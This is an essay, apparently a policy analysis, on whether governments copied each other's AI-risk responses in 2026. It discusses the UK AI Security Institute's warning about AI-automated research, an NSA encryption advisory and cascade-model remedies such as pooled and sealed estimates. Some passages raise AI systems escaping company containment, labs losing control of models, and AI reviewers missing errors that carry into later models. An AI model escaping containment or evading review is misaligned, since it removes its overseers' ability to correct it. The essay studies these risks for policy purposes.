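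On 18 November, Carney called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk". Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026) lists economic and biological dangers and threats to democracy and human dignity. A government could worry about all of these even if AI progress were slowing, so his warning is weak evidence that Canada believed the claims that AI progress was accelerating.

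### AISI's letter and the Manchester Compact

Burnham had much more evidence than most leaders. AISI's directors had briefed him on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which he asked them to publish on the day he spoke. He had also talked to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in the preceding days. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits, had just forced some services offline. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators had not yet identified them.

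According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, AISI based the letter on three years of its own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. AISI warned that using AI to develop AI could speed up progress substantially as early as 2027. At OpenAI, the average researcher's agents were doing nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year. At the prices outside customers pay, those agents would have cost about twice the researchers' salaries, excluding shares.

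Twelve times as much agent work doesn't mean twelve times as much progress, especially if people have to check it. AISI was partly concerned that people would be unable to check it. If AI produces more code and experiments than staff can review, companies will have to use other AI systems to review them, and any mistakes those systems miss could carry over into the next models. This could happen well before AI research is fully automated. Anthropic reported that AI contributed substantially to over 90% of its research, but the company had not yet seen a new model developed entirely without people.

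AISI also had its own tests, which had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and newer models were improving faster still. These tests give Britain evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' estimates, though a model that gets better at hacking isn't necessarily getting better at research.

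In the letter, AISI acknowledged that much of the data came from the developers' internal estimates, and that it didn't know when or by how much progress would accelerate. It said that shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. The Straits Times quotes AISI's conclusion that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the directors remained "highly uncertain".

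Burnham read that caveat aloud to a parliamentary committee. But the announcement on his office's website warns of a "dangerous tipping point" and leaves out the words "highly uncertain". ABC News reported that AISI believed its conclusion but "is not certain", which could also be true of someone who was 95% sure. A foreign official who read only the announcement or the news report would probably think AISI was more confident than it was, even though Britain had published the original.

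According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree on four principles:

- People can control AI systems, detect when they go wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
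- AI benefits the public, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

In Britain, Burnham immediately offered AISI's expertise to other countries, created a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, and ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. A recent budget had put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. He also promised to pass a bill requiring essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

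Rules for the laboratories will take longer. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament. The G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If the length of cyber tasks AI can handle kept doubling every five months, it would by then be about five times what it was when Burnham spoke. He admitted that the world couldn't wait for the summit. AISI plans to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami, but Inc. Russia describes them as voluntary.

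Burnham needs both American and Chinese support for the compact. A Politico analysis, relayed in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, quotes one unnamed insider who favoured something close to a "coalition of the willing" instead, and another who said success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Burnham was likely to avoid any major move in Miami and start with private talks. The EU, India and Japan also belong to the G20, and each would normally need more than a few days to give a considered response, so a lack of endorsements in the first week of December would reveal almost nothing about what they believed.

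### The American warning about encryption

Two days after Burnham's statement, American officials issued a much more secretive warning about encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Widely used methods such as RSA depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a powerful quantum computer could. Governments are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. Two widely adopted standards use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points.

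The NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, and two other federal agencies said in a joint statement on 2 December that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption currently in use. The agencies didn't name the companies or the methods, but said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

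In a separate advisory that day, the NSA sounded more worried, calling the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. It told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. Adversaries may already be storing encrypted data to read later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit yet could still expose today's secrets. The two statements are therefore compatible, but an official who read only one could be alarmed or reassured, depending on which one it was.

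The guidance gave few clues about what the companies had found. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the NSA told operators to remove several cryptographic methods, including some that secure websites and sign software. The agency doesn't approve any of those methods for national security systems, and it didn't say that anyone had broken them. It also suggested a larger version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet be upgraded.

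The timing caused further confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had published research in which an unreleased Claude model found a new approach to the mathematics behind lattice-based encryption. The company said this had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some lattice methods. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* presented the agencies' statement as following from this kind of research. But Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported that an American official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery and would not say which companies had made it.

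Cryptographers could examine Anthropic's result and quickly established its limits. The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports that Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell thought the attack would need an unrealistic amount of computing power. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the adopted post-quantum standards.

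Nobody outside the group that received the secret disclosures could check them. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new methods quickly.

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies publicly supported the guidance. Their support is useful for getting it adopted, but it isn't independent evidence about the danger, since some of them may have supplied the original discoveries.

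### What other governments could learn from the two disclosures

A ministry that reads AISI's letter can see which evidence is AISI's own and which came from companies. If the ministry has already considered Anthropic's figure of 26%, it can avoid counting that figure twice. It can also disagree with AISI's reasoning if, for instance, it expects a shortage of computing power to slow progress. In the cascade model's terms, Britain revealed much of its private signal as well as its decision.

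The American agencies revealed their decision to warn but very little of the evidence behind it. How much another government should infer from the warning depends on how likely the agencies were to issue it even if there were no serious new weakness. Suppose a ministry puts the chance of such a weakness at 10%, and thinks the NSA would be 90% likely to warn if there were one. If the NSA would also have warned 30% of the time without one, the warning raises the ministry's estimate to 25%. If that figure is 80%, the estimate rises only to about 11%.

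The NSA had other reasons to warn. In June, Trump had ordered a faster move to post-quantum methods, and from 1 January new purchases for national security systems would have to use them. The Free Press Journal noted that the advisory came only 30 days before that deadline. But the cryptography developer Filippo Valsorda told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, that such a statement from the NSA was "not business as usual".

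Copying the American decision may still be sensible. Governments already need to replace old encryption because of quantum computers, so starting earlier wastes little even if the secret discovery proves minor. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, responded that organisations with sensitive data should speed up their plans while keeping a measured approach. His centre may have seen the evidence privately, so it isn't clear that Britain was copying.

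The NSA also had a better reason for secrecy than AISI would have had. Details of a new attack could help criminals before anyone had fixed the weakness, whereas a description of how OpenAI's researchers use agents would help an attacker very little. But the same secrecy would be dangerous if Washington asked other countries to restrict AI based on undisclosed evidence, because a mistake would do much more harm and nobody else could judge whether the evidence justified the restrictions.

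### Copying or shared events

No study appears to have tested whether governments copied one another in these months. The decisions are very recent, and too few for the methods that Sebhatu and colleagues applied to lockdowns. The public record mostly suggests that governments reacted separately to the same events, influenced by interests they already had.

Burnham's office cited AISI, his talks with laboratory heads and the attack on the DWP, but no other government's decision. Commentators gave similar explanations for his change of mind. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI had seemed largely peripheral to him in July, and Tom Ough as saying that it took the attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised". The NSA and its partners cited the companies' disclosures and an existing American order. Officials don't always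 admit to following other governments, so this isn't conclusive evidence that they acted independently.

Burnham's G20 plan was public two months before the attack and the letter, so those events can explain why he spoke more urgently and took personal charge, but not the plan itself. The plan appeared two days after the declaration by Finland, Norway and their partners. That timing would fit copying, but it would fit equally well with an incoming G20 host preparing its agenda during a week when leaders at the UN were all discussing AI.

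The strength of the evidence also does not suggest a cascade towards alarm. In the simple model, later governments join in even when their own evidence points the other way. Britain's warning came relatively late and was one of the strongest of the period, but Britain had some of the best evidence outside the companies. A cascade could still start if governments without evaluators treat Burnham's statement as proof and others then copy them. The institute they would be relying on has told them how unsure it is.

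The division into two camps reflects leaders' public statements better than their knowledge of the danger. Trump had made winning the AI race with China a priority, so he would probably have rejected international guardrails whatever his officials had found. Suppose he was 95% likely to reject them if the findings were reassuring and 85% likely if they were alarming. Another government that had estimated the danger at 50% should then lower its estimate only to 47% after he rejected them.

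The same reasoning applies to the other side. If a worried government was 95% likely to sign the declaration on human control and an unworried one 80% likely, a single signature should raise the estimated chance that the government was worried from 50% to only 54%. These probabilities are guesses, but a country could belong to either camp without strong evidence about acceleration.

The December warning also makes it hard to count the United States among the governments that deny danger. American agencies acted quickly on a specific threat to their own networks while the president opposed international rules.

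The case that governments are drifting towards inaction is stronger, at least on rules for the laboratories. Britain is waiting for an international agreement, which the United States resists. If other countries wait for it too, a year could pass in which each can say that it is working on the problem. This could happen without an information cascade, because a government may believe the danger is serious and still fear that acting alone would drive companies away and achieve little.

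Countries could also become alarmed at about the same time because of a shared cause, which would look like copying. Burnham said British organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If other countries see a similar increase, several might tighten their rules within weeks. Some of the reported increase may come from organisations labelling more attacks as AI-assisted once the subject is in the news.

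### How far the pandemic comparison carries

In early 2020 governments had little information of their own about Covid-19, but they soon gained more from their hospitals, death counts and infection surveys. A government that had copied Italy in March could check within weeks how the virus was spreading at home. With AI acceleration, the most important evidence stays inside a few laboratories, so a government that waits six months may be no better informed. Inc. Russia reports AISI's concern that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them.

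Feedback on policy may also come too late. By the summer of 2020, officials could compare Covid deaths in Sweden and Denmark, however imperfectly. If no country loses control of an AI system in 2027, officials won't know whether the rules worked, countries were lucky or the warnings were exaggerated, and if a country does lose control, others may be unable to learn from it in time. Events such as the Hugging Face hack help because they are serious but survivable, though they are better evidence of whether companies can contain their agents than of how fast the next models are coming.

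The biggest difference between pandemic lockdowns and AI restrictions may be how much a country can achieve alone. A small country that locked down could prevent many of its own infections. If it restricts AI research, the leading laboratories in the United States and China will carry on almost exactly as before. Even if a disaster would do the country 100 times as much harm as a restriction, whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how much of the expected loss it would prevent.

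| Share of the loss that the country's own restriction prevents | Probability of danger needed to justify it |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |
| Less than 1% | Never justified |

A lockdown might belong in the first row and a small country's limit on AI research in the last. The result changes if countries act together. If 22 countries could each prevent 1% of the loss, and their effects added up to 22%, a joint restriction would be worthwhile for each of them at a probability of about 4.5%. This is one argument for something like the Manchester Compact.

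Small countries may have more influence over companies than over research. Aguirre's proposal to exclude unsafe companies from national markets could matter if enough countries adopted it, because companies need customers, but a company could probably give up a single small market easily.

The calculation is also different for defensive measures. Replacing old encryption or protecting the welfare system reduces a country's own risk whatever the United States and China do, much as a lockdown did. Britain and the United States both moved fastest on such measures. If copying spreads among smaller states, it will probably start with these measures, and it may well be useful.

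The United States and China have much more influence over the hazard than other governments do. Dozens of countries adopted similar responses to COVID-19, and each country's decisions mattered locally, so an exception such as Sweden did not change the pattern elsewhere. If either the United States or China refused to limit its AI laboratories, an agreement among all the other countries might protect them very little. Studies that give each country equal weight would miss this, because the number of governments that had signed a declaration could rise from 22 to 100 without any change in how the leading companies work.

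During the pandemic, many governments took the WHO's emergency declaration as a signal to act, even though the WHO advised against travel restrictions. Governments could respond similarly to AISI's letter, remembering that Britain was alarmed but forgetting the letter's caveat and proposed remedies.

Officials could also count the same evidence several times, as some may have done in March 2020. A ministry might hear about automated research from Anthropic, then from AISI's letter, then from a neighbouring government that had read the letter. AISI's own tests add new evidence, but the neighbouring government's statement may not.

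Domestic politics probably matters too. Nationalist governments were quicker to restrict travel in 2020, and American governors often acted along party lines. Trump's interest in beating China and Burnham's need to respond to an attack on a British ministry are also domestic reasons, though they favour different policies. A researcher who ignored domestic politics could mistake like-minded governments for a herd.

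Countries that report dangers can also suffer for it, as South Africa did after it reported Omicron. AISI's access to American models had already proved uncertain in the autumn, before it published a letter that reflected badly on the laboratories' ability to control their systems. There is no evidence that anyone has punished AISI for the letter. But if laboratories became less willing to share their models or data, AISI would have less to tell other governments the next time they had to decide.

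## Ways to keep national judgements independent

A cascade forms because governments see one another's decisions but not the evidence behind them, so sharing the evidence is the most direct remedy. Governments that can't or won't share it can still form their own views before looking at anyone else's, or make mistakes easier to reverse.

### What five governments gain by sharing

Suppose five governments decide in turn whether to restrict AI, with even odds of danger and signals that are right 70% of the time. If they see only one another's decisions, the fifth is right 81.9% of the time, which is the sum of three cases:

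- The first two governments have correct signals, and the rest follow them (49%).
- The first two disagree, the next two have correct signals, and the fifth follows them (20.6%).
- Both pairs disagree, and the fifth correctly follows its own signal (12.3%).

If the five governments pooled their signals and followed the majority, they would be right 83.7% of the time. Pooling changes the fifth government's decision only when the first two signals agree and the other three are all the opposite. This corrects a mistake in 3.1% of cases and causes a mistake in 1.3%. The gain is much larger with more governments.

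| Number of governments | Last government is right, seeing only decisions | Majority of pooled signals is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 83.7% |
| 11 | 84.3% | 92.2% |
| 21 | 84.5% | 97.4% |

Pooling helps even a small group more than this comparison suggests, because it also helps the governments that would have decided early. Without pooling, the five governments are right 75.7% of the time on average, and pooling raises that average by eight percentage points.

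These figures assume that governments report their signals honestly. A country that hosts the laboratories might understate the danger to avoid restrictions. If one of the five always reports a reassuring signal and the others believe it, the majority is right only 78.4% of the time and misses 35% of real dangers instead of 16%. The fifth government would then have done better by watching honest decisions. A decision is also harder to fake than a report, since a government bears the consequences of what it decides.

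Even well-meaning governments may not report everything. *Designing Social Learning* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2024) studies customers who write reviews to help later customers. A reviewer may want the next customers to buy a product even if they lose by it, because their reviews will inform the people after them. Reviewers therefore report very good and very bad experiences truthfully but are vague about middling ones. A government that had tried a reporting rule with mediocre results might similarly make the rule sound better than it was so that others would test it too. In this model, customers can get stuck only on not buying, because then nobody writes reviews.

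Bénabou and Vellodi (2025), in *(Pro-)Social Learning and Strategic Disclosure*, find that people volunteer only extreme experiences, that they disclose good news more often than bad, and that subsidising disclosure can reduce it. Governments would probably learn more from a fixed schedule that required everyone to publish their results, including ordinary ones.

### Publishing the assessment as well as the decision

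A government that publishes its estimated probability of danger lets others work out its signal even after it has joined a herd. In the simple model, the third government in a row to restrict AI would publish an estimate of 92.7% if its own signal was alarming and 70% if it was reassuring, so the fourth government could tell which signal the third had received.

Governments reveal less about their own evidence when they publish broad categories instead of exact probabilities. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe people who try to choose a number that matches their belief but can't go above 0.75. Once their beliefs are high enough, they all choose 0.75 and a cascade can form. Suppose governments called every probability above 75% "high". After three alarming signals, the fourth government would put the probability of danger at 96.7% if its own signal was alarming and 84.5% if it was reassuring,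 but it would publish "high" in both cases.

Words such as "highly uncertain", which AISI used in its November letter, also leave readers to guess the number. But a precise number can make a government seem to know more than it does. A range with an explanation would be better, if ministers and journalists repeat the range too.

Caveats often disappear when officials summarise secret evidence. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged in a classified estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. A Senate committee later found that the public version had left out many of the estimate's caveats. American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories also relied heavily on one Iraqi defector, whom German intelligence had questioned. A country that heard the claim from both Washington and Berlin would still have been relying heavily on that defector. A published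 assessment should therefore identify its sources and state how uncertain it is.

Some details need to stay secret. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a proposal from Canada's AI institute for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive details, such as datasets on biological weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. For acceleration warnings, much of the sensitive material is commercial, so a trusted auditor might be able to publish an estimate without revealing each company's spending. Other governments would still have to trust the auditor, and would struggle to tell how much the estimate overlapped with evidence they already had.

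### Collecting sealed estimates

If every government submits an estimate before any government announces one, none can copy the first to announce. An independent secretariat could collect the estimates and open them all on the same day. Governments could then discuss their reasons and revise their estimates, with the original numbers still on record.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a similar procedure, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. Experts submit estimates separately, receive an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. In an experiment published in 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions and let some of them see other people's estimates. Those students' answers moved closer together, but the group's average did not become more accurate. This supports collecting first estimates before any discussion, although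 the students saw only each other's estimates, not the reasons for them.

Governments that submit sealed estimates may still rely on the same sources. If five governments each submit 70% because they all relied on Anthropic's published figure, the average is 70%. The average is also 70% if they had independent signals, even though those signals together would justify 98.6%. To combine the estimates sensibly, the secretariat would need to know what evidence each government used.

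When governments can't keep their estimates sealed, they can at least choose a better order for sharing them. Under the Mishnah's rules for capital trials, junior judges spoke first so that they couldn't defer to their seniors. In the earlier example with one better-informed government, the cascade was wrong 25% of the time if that government went first and about 17% if it went second. Britain might help by asking less-informed governments for their views before publishing its own. But this would be a poor reason to withhold an urgent warning from countries that have little other evidence.

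A ministry without an evaluator may have no independent estimate to submit. If it feels obliged to provide one, it may copy AISI's last report. The secretariat should let it say that it doesn't know, because a missing estimate is more useful than a copied one that looks independent.

### Having some governments decide without seeing the others

Governments could make some decisions independently, as well as estimates. *Optimizing Information in the Herd* (Sgroi, 2000; published 2002) evaluates forcing some people to decide early so that later deciders can learn from their choices. Sgroi suggests that firms' promotions may serve a similar purpose, because a firm with a good product wants to keep buyers from mistakenly herding against it.

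Suppose five of 21 governments decide without seeing anyone else, and the other 16 then decide in turn after seeing all earlier decisions.

| Arrangement, with p = 0.7 | Later governments settle on the wrong action | Average number of wrong decisions among all 21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each government sees every earlier decision | 15.5% | 3.8 |
| The first five decide without seeing one another | 9.9% | 3.2 |
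| All 21 pool their signals before deciding | 2.6% | 0.6 |

The disadvantage falls on the early group, whose members are each wrong 30% of the time, compared with an average of 24% if they had watched one another. No international body can force five states to accept this, and it would be hard to keep ministers from following foreign news. A group of national institutes could more easily agree to finish their assessments on the same day.

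In *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021) ask how people should decide if they also care about those who decide later. They find that, for many common kinds of signal, people should lean against the popular choice, because departing from it is more informative.

In the simplest example, a professor and then a student choose between two kinds of research, "high-brow" and "low-brow", without knowing which will succeed. A professor who cares only about himself ignores his own evidence and chooses low-brow whenever the prior chance that high-brow will succeed is below one-third. A professor who cares only about the student does so only when that chance is below one-fifth, so even an altruistic person should sometimes ignore their own evidence.

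The simple cascade model shows the same trade-off. Suppose two governments have restricted AI, and the third agrees to follow its own signal instead of copying them. Its chance of error rises from 15.5% to 30%, but the chance that later governments settle on the wrong action falls from 15.5% to 10.3%. On average, this reduces the total number of mistakes only if at least five more governments have yet to decide.

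Smith and colleagues propose rewarding anyone whose choice the next person copies and charging the copier, much as academia rewards authors for citations. Governments are unlikely to pay one another this way, but they could publicly credit a country whose assessment others used. Giving credit simply for disagreeing, however, would encourage ministers to disagree without evidence.

They also argue that hiding early decisions is generally worse than telling each person how to use all the available information. But a government might agree to follow such instructions and then copy other governments anyway, because copying serves its own interests.

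*On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) shows how much these incentives matter. It calls learning efficient if the expected number of wrong decisions in an endless sequence is finite. In its model, the chance of a signal strong enough to put the probability of danger below some small number x is roughly proportional to x<sup>α</sup>. A larger α makes very strong signals rarer, and learning is efficient without intervention only if α is below 1.

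Brandl and colleagues prove that no rule about which past decisions to reveal can make learning efficient when α is 1 or more. At α = 1, for example, learning is inefficient even though one decider in a hundred might have evidence that puts the danger below 1%. People who see a precise summary of past decisions rely on it, so their choices reveal little about their own evidence. With a vague summary, their choices reveal more, but they make more mistakes.

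Subsidies for going against the herd can solve the problem only if the planner can offer substantial subsidies without limit. The actual cost can be as small as the planner likes because few people take up the offers, but no real government has unlimited funds to promise. However, the result concerns an endless sequence, so hiding some decisions can still help a group of 21, as in the table. Sharing all the signals would make learning efficient even if none of them were very strong.

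### Joint tests and shared reports

National institutes have begun to test models together. AISI lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They founded it in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. They confirmed its new name and a focus on measurement at a December meeting in San Diego, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

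The network ran joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, and published the results of a third in July 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led one on how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested AI agents, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). AISI does not name the United States, where many of the leading laboratories are based, among the participants in that exercise.

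Governments can learn more from shared test results than from one another's decisions. Shared results would be especially useful to a country that can't afford its own evaluator. But the third exercise was meant to improve testing methods, not to establish how fast AI was speeding up its own development.

The network's first best-practice guidance, completed in 2026, covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get the best performance from a model and keep useful logs. Shared methods help institutes tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or the tests, but they can also lead every institute to the same error. If a shared method gives every institute the wrong result 10% of the time, adding institutes cannot bring the group's error rate below 10%. Some institutes should therefore check important results with different methods.

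Independent testing also takes money and time. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. They can then start with a quick test and investigate further only if it finds something. This is sensible, but a government may still have to act before the work is finished. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 89 days, then by the end of a three-month evaluation, newer models may already handle tasks twice as long as the tested model can.

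Shared scientific reports can reach many more governments. About 30 countries have backed the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, which followed a May meeting on priorities for safety research, has contributors from Fudan and Zhejiang universities, Huawei and Japan's AI Safety Institute. Such a varied group can examine each claim from several perspectives, and a small ministry can read the group's conclusions without first deciding whether to trust the US or Chinese government.

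A good report can make decisions worse if governments see it before recording their own judgements. Suppose a report is right 75% of the time, and each government's own signal is right 70% of the time. If the governments see the report first, they all follow it and ignore their own signals, as they did with the better-informed first mover in the earlier example, so they are all wrong together 25% of the time. If five governments instead record their own signals first and then pool them with the report, they are right 85.9% of the time.

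Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that extra public information can reduce welfare in this way. The danger is smaller if the report is very reliable, or if it presents its evidence clearly enough for governments to combine it with their own. The report should also describe disagreements among its authors instead of replacing them with one agreed sentence.

Several reports may also share authors. Bengio contributed to both *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and the International AI Safety Report, so a ministry that found the same argument in both shouldn't assume that two unrelated groups had reached it.

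### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Governments can also agree on what they will do if a particular measurement passes a threshold. They would then respond to the measurement instead of waiting to see who moves first. In the earlier two-government waiting game, when both governments had alarming signals, there was about a one-in-four chance that neither would ever act. They could have avoided this by agreeing to compare signals and to act together if both were alarming.

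Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. Possible indicators include AI's share of research contributions and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Employees of several AI companies made a related request in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could control the pace of AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point (Fortune, 2026).

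A badly chosen trigger can cause every government that uses it to make the same mistake. In June 2009 the WHO followed its rules in declaring swine flu a pandemic. Those rules were based on how far the virus had spread and not on its severity, which governments also needed to know. The declaration activated some governments' contracts to buy vaccine. The outbreak proved milder than many had feared, and several countries were left with large amounts of unused vaccine.

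An AI trigger based on the share of research that AI "leads" would have a similar weakness, and the company would also supply the figure. The company could change its definition of "leads" or avoid recording work that might push the share over the threshold. An agreement could require confirmation from an outside evaluator and a second indicator before governments imposed a burdensome restriction. Requiring both would reduce false alarms but make it easier to miss a real danger. A single alarming figure could still lead to a less burdensome step, such as an audit.

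Governments can also break the agreement once the threshold is reached. A minister who accepted the threshold when it seemed distant may find reasons to reinterpret it later, especially if a rival country has not agreed to it. Triggers written into domestic law would be harder to ignore than a diplomatic promise, but also harder to correct if the indicator turned out to be useless.

### End dates and reviews

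End dates on restrictions can limit how long a mistaken cascade lasts, because anyone who wants to keep a restriction must make the case for renewing it. End dates don't prevent a cascade from starting.

An end date on emergency powers may do little more than postpone a permanent law. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 were set to expire after two years, and the House of Commons had to consider renewing them every six months. It renewed them each time, although ministers dropped some powers along the way. The US Congress put end dates on 16 surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

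In the cascade model, a review helps only if it brings in evidence that the earlier decisions did not reveal. A government that joined a cascade of restrictions despite its own reassuring signal puts the probability of danger at 70%. If it reviews the same information a year later, it will reach the same answer. In a useful review, the government would first make a fresh national assessment, and only then look at how many other countries had kept their restrictions.

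If all countries review their rules in the same month, they may herd again. Staggered reviews would let later countries learn from the results of any early repeals, but would also give them earlier decisions to copy. Governments could avoid some of this copying by sealing their assessments before the first review.

Companies may also delay complying with a restriction that they expect to expire. If the danger is real, a divided parliament could let a necessary rule lapse without deciding to. A review that leaves the rule in place until lawmakers vote prevents such a lapse, but it removes much of the pressure to reconsider. An automatic end date seems best suited to drastic measures based on weak evidence, while an inexpensive reporting rule could continue unless lawmakers repealed it.

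### Protecting whoever reports first

The other remedies depend on governments receiving evidence. A country that expects to be punished for revealing a danger, as South Africa was after it reported Omicron, has a reason to delay or keep quiet.

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can generally avoid an FAA penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. An AI incident system could similarly protect laboratories that promptly report unintended failures, while still letting governments punish concealment.

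Payments can also discourage waiting. When British authorities cull poultry to control bird flu, they pay farmers for healthy birds but not for those that are already sick. A farmer who waits while the disease spreads therefore receives less. In the earlier disease-reporting example, a country lost 10 by reporting first, but neither country would gain by waiting if that loss were below 5. A fund that covered slightly more than half the loss would therefore remove the incentive to wait.

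When a country reports an incident, other governments could promise to restrict only the AI model involved, not all the country's models, and to review the restriction within weeks. They could also help the country investigate. Such promises would be hard to keep if the report suggested that a laboratory had lost control of several models, since broader restrictions might be justified. Compensation could encourage countries to exaggerate minor incidents or take less care to prevent them, so payment should depend on independent confirmation and reasonable precautions.

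These measures would protect a country from other governments, but they wouldn't stop a laboratory from withholding its next model from an institute such as AISI. A legal right to test models would offer better protection, although Britain could enforce it against a foreign laboratory only if the laboratory wanted to keep doing business there.
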